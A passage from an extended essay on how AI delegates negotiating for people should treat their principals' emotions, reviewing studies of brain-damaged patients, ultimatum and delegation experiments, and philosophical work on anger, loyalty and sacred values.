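Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) found in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* that the patients who fail the card game can invest well, so losing emotion does not always damage judgment. They gave each participant $20, which would become a gift certificate at the end, and 20 chances to invest a dollar. If the participant invested, the experimenter tossed a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. Investing a dollar was therefore worth $1.25 on average, against $1 for keeping it, and someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

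The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage to one of several areas that process emotion with 19 healthy people and with seven patients whose damage lay outside the emotion circuits. Eight of the 15 had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area Elliot lost. All 15 did poorly on the Iowa task.

| | Damage to emotion circuits | Healthy | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
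| Invested, all rounds | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average earnings | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at first. The healthy people then became more cautious, especially right after a loss. Each coin toss is independent of the last, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain why losing one toss would make someone less willing to bet on the next, though it might justify investing less throughout.

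These patients seem to be less affected by their latest loss, which could explain both why they did well here and why they did badly with the cards. Ignoring a loss hurts performance in the card game, where the loss is information about the deck, but helps with coin tosses, where it contains no information about the next toss. The researchers make a related point, that their investors knew the odds whereas the card players had to discover them.

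For some errands, then, a delegate without feelings has an advantage. If a principal sends it to pursue twenty small refunds from unrelated companies, a refusal from the third shouldn't discourage it from pursuing the rest. But Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Baba Shiv*, an article about the study, reports Shiv's caution that damage like the patients' harms people's lives, even though being less emotional can sometimes help.

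### Patients who refused more

Koenigs and Tranel's *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2007) found that patients like Elliot refuse offers in the ultimatum game more often than healthy people do. The patients responded to 22 proposers, each dividing $10, and the difference appeared at offers of $3, $2 and $1. The simplest reading of Damasio predicts instead that these patients would take the money, because they wouldn't feel insulted.

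Koenigs and Tranel think the damaged region normally helps people control an emotional reaction. According to *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, everyone dislikes the unfair offer at first, but a healthy person reconsiders it in light of the money and becomes more willing to accept. A patient who can't do this is left with the first reaction. On this view, the patients' problem in the ultimatum game is too much anger, or anger they can't moderate.

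Patients of the same kind look cold in other settings. They tend to say it is right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares this with the ultimatum game result and concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both. It also points out that the ultimatum game involved real money, while the trolley was hypothetical. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* used a model much like Fehr and Schmidt's, with separate terms for guilt and envy, and found that six such patients showed less guilt than normal. A person can evidently lose some of the guilt that would make a promise credible and still get angry enough to turn down $2.

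So these patients are a poor model for an emotion-free delegate, which would take the landlord's $200, whereas Elliot might well refuse it.

### What a machine needs in order to choose

A machine may not need feelings to choose well, even if people do. Damasio's theory is about a creature that has a body and can't examine every option in time. A short program could play the Iowa task by trying each deck several times, keeping a running average of the results, and then drawing from the deck with the highest average. It would favor deck B through the early wins and abandon it after the first $1,250 penalty. Maia and McClelland similarly point out that many models of unconscious learning in people work by adjusting the strengths of connections in a neural network, without any bodily signal.

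A defender of Damasio could answer that the running average is a kind of marker. That seems fair, but then a chooser only needs some value attached to each option, and a number will do. The emotion-free delegate already has such numbers, so it wouldn't have the trouble telling options apart that Damasio attributes to Elliot.

### What a delegate loses by ignoring feelings

If the tenant's feelings record what experience has taught her to seek and avoid, a delegate that ignores them discards evidence about her. This is true whether the record is in her body or only in her brain, and whether or not she is conscious of it, so most of the objections to Damasio don't affect this argument.

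The dispute over what the card players knew affects how a delegate could get this evidence. If the 1997 paper was right that people's feelings reflect what they have learned before they can report it, the tenant can't write a complete mandate in advance. Part of what she has learned will show only when she reacts to a real offer, so the delegate should let her see the $200 offer before accepting it. If Maia and McClelland are right, she could report most of what she has learned beforehand, provided that the delegate asks well. Questions like "How do you feel about this landlord?" missed what the players knew. The delegate would do better to ask her to rate several possible settlements and say what she expects to happen if she refuses each one.

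Her physical reactions would be a poor basis for judging what she wants. A delegate with a wrist sensor could detect that the offer had made her sweat, but with a correlation of 0.22, sweating is a weak guide to anyone's choices, and the players in Tomb's study sweated before options they wanted.

The card game is also limited as evidence for the evaluative claim because the experimenters chose the goal, which was to win money. At most, the game can show that feelings help people reach a goal they already have. It can't show whether feelings also reveal what is worth wanting, and philosophers who regard emotions as judgments of value answer that question on other grounds. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) provides a little evidence. Patients chose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and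 no experimenter had decided which options were best. Their choices varied more from one occasion to the next than other people's did, but were still consistent with an underlying ranking, in which someone who prefers one painting to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. The damage seems to have made their preferences less steady without destroying them.

### A feeling learned in misleading conditions

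A feeling is only as reliable as the experience that produced it, and that experience can mislead. A player who stopped after eight cards from deck B would like the deck, even though it loses money in the long run. If she then sent a delegate to play for her, and the delegate had seen the full list of payoffs, it should disregard her fondness for B because she wants to win and B would make her lose money.

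The tenant's case is harder. Suppose half of all landlords who blame a tenant for damage are lying, and that years of renting have given her a sinking feeling that comes with 80% of the liars and 20% of the honest ones. When she has the feeling, the probability that the landlord is lying is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A delegate that ignores the feeling, and has nothing else to go on, is stuck at 50%.

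Suppose instead that all her earlier flats came through one agency, which cheated her three times and always wrote in stiff legal language. That language now triggers the feeling, but honest landlords use it as often as dishonest ones. She gets the feeling with 80% of landlords in each group, so the same calculation gives 0.5. The feeling is as strong as before, and she may be just as sure of it, but it provides no evidence about whether this landlord is lying. A delegate that treated it as proof of a lie would refuse honest landlords on her behalf.

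The AI can find out which history she has by asking when she last felt this way and what had happened, and it can check the landlord's claim against her photographs. It can discount her feeling as evidence that he is lying without discarding all of it. The agency taught her something false about legal language, but she also learned how much she hates being cheated, and the agency's letters give no reason to think she is wrong about that. If the photographs show that this landlord is lying, her hatred of being cheated still matters in deciding whether to take his $200.

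Sometimes the misleading conditions affect the preference itself. The shop owner stays with his supplier because she gave him credit in a bad year, and he believed she was taking a risk for his sake. Suppose his delegate discovers that a government scheme had guaranteed the loans and paid her a fee for each one. He was grateful for a sacrifice she never made. Once he knows this, he might switch to the cheaper rival at once, or he might find that he has other reasons to stay after years of dealing with her. The delegate can't tell which he would prefer, so it has to tell him about the scheme and ask.

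## What anger and loyalty say about value

The shop owner's gratitude was mistaken, because his supplier never made the sacrifice he was grateful for. A headache can be painful or badly timed, but it can't be mistaken, because it isn't about anything. If emotions were like headaches, the tenant's anger would be one more discomfort for her delegate to weigh against $200. The evaluative claim requires emotions to be about something, so that they can be right or wrong about it.

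### Emotions as evaluations

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three main approaches to what emotions are. On a feeling theory, the tenant's anger is how it feels to her, and on a motivational theory, it is what it drives her to do. On an evaluative theory, her anger at the landlord is seeing him as having wronged her, just as fear of a dog is seeing it as dangerous.

Evaluative theorists disagree about what kind of "seeing" this is. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgments about things that matter to a person's life and that she doesn't fully control. Olson (2023), reviewing Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism*, describes a standard difficulty for such views, which is that many people who are afraid of flying know that planes are safer than cars, and so would have to hold contradictory judgments. Christine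 Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions instead. A person can know that two lines are the same length and still see one as longer, without contradicting herself. Ronald de Sousa, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), traced each emotion to "paradigm scenarios", the typical situations in which a child first learns it. Later experience can extend these scenarios, which would explain how a tenant cheated by one agency might come to see an insult in any stiff legal letter.

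The rival view is that emotions merely cause behavior. On this view, the tenant's anger makes her refuse much as a few drinks might, and her delegate can learn no more about the landlord from the anger than from the drinks.

But people usually treat anger as something a person can have a reason for. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) gives the example of someone who is angry because a friend was late again. The friend replies that he had told her he would be late. They are arguing about whether she has a reason to be angry, which they couldn't do about a headache. Srinivasan adds that bigots dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, which shifts attention from whether she has a reason to what is wrong with her. A delegate that labels the furious tenant an "irritable customer" does the same thing, though without malice.

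A defender of the causal view could reply that these arguments concern the beliefs behind the anger, so the delegate could record the tenant's belief that the landlord lied and ignore the anger itself. To test this reply, suppose a pill would remove her anger but leave the belief. If the anger is only a discomfort, she should take the pill and sign. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, finds it monstrous, or at least inhuman, to think that nothing would be lost if we numbed our grief or rage because it hurt or got in the way of our plans. Yao's view rests on intuition, and some tenants would gladly take the pill.

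D'Arms has a different reason to doubt that beliefs about plain facts are enough. In his interview with Scarantino, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016), he imagines a rational alien without emotions. The alien understands harms and their probabilities, but not why people call only some of them "dangers". You can choke on a cherry, yet eating cherries isn't dangerous. D'Arms thinks people draw this line where fear makes sense. Calling an offer "insulting" may be similar. A delegate can see that $200 is less than $250, but to see that $200 is an insult and $250 is merely low, it has to know what people have reason to be angry about. A language model could probably learn this from human writing without feeling anything, but it would be learning a distinction that people draw because they get angry.

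### Whether an emotion fits

Philosophers say that an emotion fits when its object really has the feature the person sees in it. Fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one. D'Arms and Jacobson compare this with the truth of a belief. If someone offers you $1,000 to believe that it is raining, the money gives you a reason to try, but it isn't evidence of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* makes the same point about desire. If wanting happiness made people less likely to become happy, they would have a reason to stop wanting it, but happiness would be no less desirable.

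In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), D'Arms and Jacobson criticize philosophers who infer that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Suppose someone makes a cruel joke about your friend. Loyalty may require you not to laugh, but the joke may still be funny. Or suppose a nurse is cleaning a soldier's disfiguring wound. It would be kinder not to feel disgust, but that doesn't make the wound any less disgusting.

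They wrote about moral reasons, but the inference fails in the same way when the reason is prudence. The tenant's anger may cost her $200. That gives her a reason to calm down, but it isn't evidence about whether the landlord lied about the floor. The case for the emotion-free delegate relied on the premise that anger makes people refuse outcomes that are better for them. Even where that is true, they may still be right about what made them angry.

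Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson find the fallacy in too many places. One of their examples is Gabrielle Taylor, who sympathized with the idea that anger is never justified because it is wrong to be so concerned with what one is due. They reply that this would show only that people ought not to be angry, and that the anger might still fit. Yao calls this a strained reading. On her view, nobody comes to feel the right way without also caring about the right things, so a fault in what someone cares about can also be a fault in how she sees a situation. For example, a tenant who cares too much about what she is owed might see a $20 cleaning charge as an outrage. But Yao agrees that the bad effects of an emotion don't make it inaccurate, and losing $200 is only an effect.

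### Anger that is apt but costly

Srinivasan applies the same distinction to politics. She opens with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley accepted that Black Americans were in a "dastardly situation", but he told Baldwin to concentrate on what could be done about it and warned that a confrontation would lead to violence. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique of anger and traces it to the Stoics. She grants for the sake of argument that anger generally makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be apt, her word for fitting.

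Srinivasan begins by distinguishing anger from disappointment. If the tenant is disappointed that the landlord kept her deposit, she wishes he hadn't, but if she is angry, she sees it as something he shouldn't have done. Her anger is therefore apt only if he committed a moral violation. She must also know about the violation and be angry because of it and in proportion to it. Srinivasan's example of disproportion is a lifelong fury at someone who lied about liking a meal. None of these conditions depends on what the anger will achieve, so anger can meet all of them and still leave the angry person worse off.

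It isn't obvious why apt anger should matter to people if it does them no good. Srinivasan asks us to imagine a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything morality requires, but feels nothing about injustice. This person seems to lack something, much like someone who knows which paintings are beautiful but never enjoys one. A skeptic can say that only actions matter, so anger is valuable only when it gets people to act. Srinivasan answers that the same argument would imply that neither the enjoyment of beauty nor knowledge has value.

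Srinivasan thinks that giving up apt anger to improve one's situation may sometimes be right, but that it is a real sacrifice, and that critics like Buckley need an argument for why prudence should take priority. For victims of injustice, having to make this choice is a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice. In an interview, Srinivasan and Law (2025) discuss a foreign student in the United States who risks deportation if she speaks out about a war. A friend's advice to hide her anger may be good, but only because of how the authorities would treat her.

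This argument is about being angry, whereas the delegate has to decide whether to refuse $200. People find it hard to separate the feeling from the behavior. Srinivasan says that anger shows in the face and voice, and that members of nonviolent movements need long training to stay outwardly calm. A delegate makes the separation easy. The tenant can shout in her kitchen while it writes politely to the landlord, so she doesn't have to calm down to get her money. But Srinivasan also thinks that anger is a way of calling on others to recognize a wrong, and a polite delegate that never mentions the wrong doesn't do this.

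### Whether angry people want payback

In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Nussbaum argues that ordinary anger is never apt, even when the wrong is real. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To be angry with someone is partly to want them to suffer for what they did.
2. People who want this either believe that the suffering will make up for the harm, which is false, or want to lower the offender's status relative to their own, which is a bad thing to want.
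3. Anger that rests on this false belief or this bad wish is not apt.
4. So ordinary anger is never apt.

In a review of *Anger and Forgiveness*, Thomason quotes Nussbaum, who calls the belief that payback cancels pain "magical thinking" and the concern with status "narcissistic". If the tenant refuses the $200 so that the landlord loses his $800, she still doesn't have her deposit. If she wants to bring him down relative to herself, refusing works, because he loses four times as much as she does. Nussbaum's objection in that case is that she shouldn't care so much about status.

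Srinivasan denies that anger has to include a wish for the offender to suffer. When a friend betrays us, we may want her to recognize the pain she has caused. Recognizing it may well hurt her, but we wouldn't be satisfied if she broke her leg instead. Nussbaum denies Srinivasan's assumption that a real and proportionate grievance can be enough to make anger apt. She thinks the wish for payback spoils anger, however bad the offense was.

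Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, whose whole content is "How outrageous! Something must be done about this". Her disagreement with Srinivasan may therefore be partly about which states to call anger. They still differ, because someone feeling Transition-Anger is looking for something to do, while the anger Srinivasan defends can be apt when nothing will help.

D'Arms and Jacobson agree with Nussbaum that angry people aim at retaliation, and suspect that decent people often don't notice this motive in themselves. But they think anger can still be fitting. They would presumably see Nussbaum's point about status as a case of the moralistic fallacy, since a wish can be ugly even when the angry person is right about what happened to her. Olson finds it perverse to say that parents who are angry with their children typically want to retaliate. He also notes that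 D'Arms and Jacobson let critical reflection discredit some widespread human tendencies, perhaps including xenophobia, and asks why it couldn't discredit the wish to retaliate too.

The bargaining experiments suggest that people who refuse unfair offers want different things. Xiao and Houser's responders refused less often once they could complain, so they may have wanted recognition, as Srinivasan would expect. Responders in the study by Buskens and colleagues seldom refused unless doing so took away the proposer's share, so they seem more likely to have wanted payback.

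What the tenant wants matters more for the delegate's decision than what philosophers call it. If she wants action or recognition, the delegate can complain on her behalf and still take the $200. It needs to refuse the money only if she wants the landlord to lose his $800, an aim Nussbaum thinks nobody should have.

### Twenty years and a 3% saving

Suppose the shop owner has bought from the same supplier for twenty years and spends $50,000 a year with her. He tells his delegate to keep costs down. When the delegate switches to a rival that offers the same goods for 3% less and reports a saving of $1,500 a year, the shop owner is appalled.

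Perhaps the delegate only misjudged how much he values staying with her. If staying is worth $2,000 a year to him, he would rather pay the extra $1,500. On this view, loyalty is a preference over outcomes like any other, and he should be glad to switch for a saving of 5%, or $2,500. The delegate can find out how much staying is worth to him and include it in its calculation.

But loyalty may instead be part of the relationship itself. If the buyer and seller would each have dropped the other at any time for an offer 3% better, they have had twenty years of purchases and no loyalty, even if nobody ever made such an offer. Joseph Raz described a similar feature of close relationships in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Many people would take a well-paid job that kept them away from their spouse for a month, but would be indignant if someone offered them money simply to stay away for a month.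 Refusing to put a price on a spouse's company is part of being a good spouse.

If loyalty works this way, the delegate can damage the relationship without leaving the supplier. Suppose it checks rivals' prices every night and stays with her only because nobody has yet beaten the $2,000 threshold. Her orders and the accounts are unchanged, but her customer is now always ready to leave, and she would probably mind if she found out.

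Even a loyal owner might have to leave her if his shop would close unless he cut his costs by a fifth, and few people would blame him. He would probably tell her first and feel bad about it. D'Arms and Jacobson think that guilt can fit even when someone has acted rightly. Their example is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet will succeed at Troy. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, he betrayed her, so guilt fits. Olson replies that any such betrayal may be wrong in one respect even if it is right overall, in which case guilt is still a response to a moral wrong. On either view, if the shop owner feels guilty after a switch that saved his business, the delegate shouldn't conclude that the switch was a mistake.

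In *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), Simon Keller defines loyalty as taking something's side, partly out of feeling, because of a special relationship a person believes they have with it. People can therefore be loyal to things that don't deserve it, such as crime families, so Keller denies that loyalty is good in itself. When loyalty is good, it is good because of the particular relationship. Twenty years with the supplier don't establish much on their own, since he may have stayed out of habit while she quietly overcharged him.

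Keller also argues that loyalty can distort what people believe. A good friend is inclined to think better of your poetry than it deserves, and a patriot may read his country's history selectively because he needs to admire it. Loyalty may likewise lead the shop owner to believe that his supplier is unusually reliable, and he may then give her reliability as his reason for being loyal. The delegate has the delivery records and can tell him if she was late as often as other suppliers. He can then decide whether the relationship is worth $1,500 without overestimating her reliability.

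### When money makes an offer worse

Some people say they would not give up certain things for any amount of money. Psychologists call these protected or sacred values. Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against money, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another. In an experiment he published with several colleagues in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a large sum on saving a boy's life. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he then saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time. The shop owner's supplier might similarly disapprove of the nightly price checks, though much less strongly.

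In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants read the basic deal. Others read a version with an added material benefit, or one in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the other side's symbolic concession reduced them. The material benefit did not cause this increase among people who were willing in principle to compromise. These were questionnaire answers, and people might respond differently to a real treaty.

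A delegate that thinks only in terms of money can misread such a negotiation, because it takes each refusal to mean that the price is too low. Suppose the landlord's delegate offers the tenant *t* dollars to sign a statement that she ruined the floor. The delegate assumes that signing is as bad for her as losing a fixed amount, say $300, so it expects her to value the deal at *t* − 300 and to accept any payment above $300.

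Suppose, however, that the payment itself offends her, because he is paying her to confess to something she didn't do. If each extra dollar adds $1.50 to her distaste, the deal is worth

*t* − (300 + 1.5*t*) = −300 − 0.5*t*

At $200 this is −$400, and at $400 it is −$500. Each higher offer makes her more determined to refuse, and the delegate takes each refusal as a reason to offer more. If the landlord instead drops the statement and withdraws his accusation, the distaste disappears and she is happy to take $200.

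An emotion-free delegate working for the tenant can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the landlord offers her $200 and a written admission that the floor was already damaged. If the admission has no material value, the delegate will give it up for one more dollar.

Displays of anger can also backfire when a sacred value is involved. In Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, 332 people imagined that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to share medicine, water, food and money with another family. They negotiated with a program that made a fixed series of offers and showed either an angry or a sad face. Before the negotiation, 44% of those in the analysis said they should not give up the medicine however great the benefits. These participants conceded less to the angry face and more to the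 sad one. Van Kleef and his colleagues found that in ordinary negotiations, people tend to concede more to an angry opponent. A delegate that had learned from price negotiations to send angry messages could therefore do harm in a dispute about something the other side holds sacred.

A delegate shouldn't take every "never" literally, because a tough bargainer would also say "not at any price." Some participants in the earthquake study were protecting medicine for a minor cold. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often gave up an absolute position once they had thought of counterexamples to it. A kitchen floor also matters far less to people than land or a right of return, so the tenant may well have a price. The delegate can learn more by changing what it offers than by raising the amount. If an apology softens her position and another $100 makes her angrier, she probably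 wasn't holding out for money.

### Informative but mistaken

If emotions are evaluations, the tenant's anger is evidence about both what she values and what the landlord did. But people can evaluate things wrongly, and even fitting anger doesn't settle whether to refuse $200. Srinivasan allows that prudence may sometimes outweigh it.

D'Arms compares the ways an emotion can go wrong to two faults in a cooling system. The system may fail to keep a room at the temperature on the dial, or someone may have set the dial to the wrong temperature. Similarly, the tenant may be angry about something she wouldn't consider wrong if she knew the facts, for instance if she thinks the landlord invented an $800 repair that he actually paid for. Her delegate can show her the bill. Or her standards may be at fault, for instance if she thinks tenants should never have to pay for damage they cause. Her delegate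 can't correct that with a document, and she may reasonably ask why her delegate's view of what tenants owe should count for more than hers.

People can also be right that they were wronged but mistaken about who did it. In the interview with Law, Srinivasan says that some Trump voters are angry about real economic insecurity but direct their anger at migrants and minorities, who did not cause it. Similarly, suppose that in the deposit dispute a letting agent invented the damage, charged the landlord $800 for a repair that never took place, and kept the money. The landlord believes the agent and offers the tenant the remaining $200. The tenant is furious with him, though his only mistake was to trust the agent. A delegate that acted on her anger would turn down an honest offer, and one that ignored it would take the $200 and never discover the fraud. A delegate that treated her anger as a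 reason to ask for the repair invoice might recover the other $800.

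## Separating a settled concern from a passing mood

Suppose the tenant got a parking fine an hour before the landlord's $200 offer arrived. Psychologists call an emotion integral when it concerns the decision at hand and incidental when it carries over from something unrelated. Her anger at being called a liar is integral to the deposit dispute, and her anger about the fine is incidental. Only the integral anger is evidence about the landlord or what matters to her in the dispute. But she feels a single bad mood and may not be able to tell how much of it comes from each cause.

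### Moods that set a precedent

A mood can affect decisions after it has gone, so waiting may not be enough, even though the fine should bother her less tomorrow. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (2009), Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely made some participants angry and others happy, then gave them an unfair offer in an ultimatum game. The angry participants rejected it more often, and the two groups still behaved differently in later games, after the mood had worn off. Andrade and Ariely suggest that people try to be consistent with their earlier choices and treat their own reaction as a guide to how others would react.

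If the tenant refuses an offer on the day of the fine, she may conclude that she is someone who doesn't take such offers, and refuse the next one when she is calm. A delegate that learned from her past decisions could make this mistake more often than she does, because its records would include the refusal but not the fine.

People also misjudge how much their current state affects what they want. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. Someone in a "cold" state, calm and comfortable, underestimates how differently she will choose when she is angry, hungry or in pain. In a "hot" state, she underestimates how much her wishes depend on that state and how soon it will pass. In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often, although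 their hunger that day did not affect how hungry they would be in a week.

The gap can lead people to give bad instructions whether they are calm or upset. When the tenant calmly told her delegate to get back what it could, she didn't foresee how the $200 offer would feel. If she now types "never accept less than $500 from anyone", she fails to foresee how she will feel next month.

### Ten minutes and a day

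*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2011) tested a short delay in the ultimatum game. When responders answered at once, they accepted fewer than 20% of low offers. When they had to wait about ten minutes, they accepted between 60% and 80%. The effect may be unusually large because these responders accepted so few low offers without a delay. In most experiments, people accept about half of the offers near 20% of the pot, so there is less room for a delay to raise acceptance.

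A much longer delay can also have no effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large online ultimatum experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. Some participants played for cash, and others for lottery tickets that could win one of several large prizes. Waiting a day reduced rejections of unfair offers among those playing for tickets, who had rejected fewer to begin with, but made no difference among those playing for cash. The discussion paper describes the lottery as a way to imitate high stakes and reports that the contrast was greatest among participants with lower cognitive abilities.

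Perhaps waiting a day helps people notice what they are giving up, but changes their minds only if they badly want it. Refusing a small sum to avoid an unfair deal can seem just as sensible the next day. If so, the people who kept refusing cash weren't in a passing mood. The tenant's $200 matters more to her than a few dollars would, so she is more likely to change her mind overnight, but her delegate can't assume that she will.

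A delegate that always waits also creates a strategic problem. Suppose landlords expect tenants to respond to a $200 offer as Grimm and Mengel's responders did to low offers. If tenants answer at once and 20% accept, the landlord earns 0.2 × $800 = $160 on average. If they wait and 70% accept, he earns 0.7 × $800 = $560. An equal split, which nearly everyone accepts, earns him about $500. So he does better offering half to a tenant who answers at once and $200 to one whose delegate makes her wait. Waiting may help her judge a given offer well, but if landlords know she will wait, she will get worse offers.

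### Whether the cool answer is the real one

If the tenant refuses today and accepts tomorrow, tomorrow's answer may seem to be what she really wants, because by then the parking fine will matter less and she will have had time to look for her photographs. She will also have to live with the result long after her anger has passed.

But a delay that removes the incidental part of her anger also dulls her sense that the landlord wronged her. That sense may have been accurate, and the delay doesn't change the fact that he lied. The empathy gap applies to calm people too, so tomorrow she may not remember why signing seemed unbearable. In the working-paper version of their study, Grimm and Mengel say that their results raise questions about how far people's decisions reveal their preferences. If ten minutes can turn most refusals into acceptances, an observer who sees one decision learns only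 what the person wanted at that moment.

Asking more than once can help. Suppose the tenant's minimum acceptable offer is $400 on the day of the fine, $250 the next day and $250 a week later. The extra $150 was probably the mood, and $250 looks like a settled view, so she would still refuse the $200. But if her answers are $400, $250, $120 and $20, and still falling, there is no more reason to treat one as her real minimum than another, and a delegate that chooses when to ask is in effect choosing her minimum.

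Calm people don't always favor accepting, either. When people make their decisions calmly before any offer arrives, they tend to refuse more.

### Deciding before the offer arrives

Giving a delegate instructions usually means deciding in advance. In one experiment by de Melo and colleagues, 198 people responded to a proposer scripted to offer only two or three lottery tickets out of 20. Some answered the offer themselves, while others programmed an agent by choosing in advance whether it should accept or reject each possible offer. Averaged over an ultimatum game and an impunity game, people who answered directly accepted 62% of the unfair offers, while those who programmed an agent accepted 39%. In a separate experiment, proposers were slightly more generous when they acted through an agent, offering an average of 7.2 tickets instead of 6.4.

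The researchers call this behavior fairer in the sense that people followed a norm of fairness more closely, which can leave them worse off. In another experiment, participants sold a consignment of phones to a buyer who conceded almost nothing. Of those who negotiated directly, 44% reached a deal, compared with 23% of those who programmed an agent. Participants who made no deal got no tickets for the cash prize.

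The machine itself doesn't seem to cause the difference. Experimental economists often use the strategy method, in which a responder states in advance how she would answer every possible offer, and the experimenter applies her answer to the offer she gets. De Melo and colleagues found that participants accepted 46% of unfair offers under the strategy method, 45% through an agent they had programmed and 60% when they responded directly.

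The researchers think this happens because planning for every case makes people look for a consistent rule. If the tenant sees only the $200 offer, she just decides whether to take it. If she has to go down a list from $0 to $1,000, she has to draw a line somewhere, and she will want one she can justify. "At least half of what I can prove he owes me" is easier to defend than "$190, because I need the money." The researchers also cite evidence that people think about distant events more abstractly, and that moral principles are more abstract than the attraction of a particular sum. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants who used the strategy method both decided early and considered every offer.

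Not every study finds this effect. De Melo and colleagues cite experiments in which people programmed agents to be more demanding or to act more like the self-interested player of game theory. They also cite an experiment in which the strategy method made no difference in two other games.

Still, delaying the answer in the cooling-off experiments made people accept more offers, whereas deciding in advance made them refuse more, even though both should reduce the influence of sudden anger. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what people are considering matters as well as how calm they are. People deciding in advance are considering what kind of offer they would put up with, while people who already have an offer are considering a definite sum they can have by saying yes. The tenant's calm instruction last month could therefore differ from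 her calm answer tomorrow, and her delegate can't choose between them by picking the calmer one.

### Cooperating through a machine

Advance decisions can also make people more considerate. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports experiments in which people chose between their own comfort and a shared benefit. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans decided whether to run the air conditioning in a stopped, simulated car or turn it off to save energy. Those who programmed the car in advance turned it off more often than those who decided as they went along. The difference remained in a later experiment where people could change their instructions at any time, so being bound by an earlier choice can't be the whole explanation.

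The researchers attribute the more selfless decisions to short-term rewards becoming less salient when people program a machine ahead of time. For example, someone writing a rule for a car doesn't feel the heat that someone sitting in it would on a hot day. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that the result surprised the team. Gratch said that earlier research on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers in all.

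Deciding in advance may also protect cooperation from people's reactions to each other. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had groups of six try to prevent a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. The group just reaches the target if everyone gives 2 units per round, but each player would rather let the others contribute.

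Eight of 12 groups succeeded when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when they chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them and 7 of 8 when they set a program's rules themselves. These numbers are small, and most of the difference would have disappeared if two more of the 12 groups had succeeded. The groups that played for themselves also came from an earlier experiment.

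The proposed explanation involves fear of betrayal. A player who sees others giving nothing may stop giving too, out of resentment or to avoid being exploited. A program chosen before the game has no such feelings to act on. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper, contrast deciding in advance what one wants with reacting emotionally to the other players. They also report that most participants who had used a program would rather play for themselves next time.

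A follow-up experiment, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), tested 115 groups of four, with a 50% risk of losing everything if the group failed. People who delegated contributed in more rounds, but their groups were no more successful. When players could choose among five contribution levels instead of three, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, significantly more than the groups that delegated. Players who see that the fund is too low can add a little more, while a program may overshoot or fall short of the target. But in the three-level version, groups that played directly and lost because of freeloaders tended to give up when they unexpectedly got a second game, while groups that delegated tended to correct their earlier failure.

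When the tenant sets her delegate's behavior in advance, she keeps her temper from overriding a considered policy, but she also gives up reactions that might have shown her that it needed changing.

### How a bad experience changes the instructions

The instructions people give depend on the circumstances in which they give them. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people which tactics they would authorize, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("certainly"). The tactics included misstating one's goals, withholding information and showing anger to win concessions. In a study of 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent endorsed such deceptive tactics slightly more than those who imagined negotiating in person, with averages of 4.17 and 3.86. Thinking about a delegate therefore made these participants less scrupulous,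 whereas it had made de Melo's participants fairer. But the studies asked different questions, and a person can insist on an equal split and still be willing to lie to get it.

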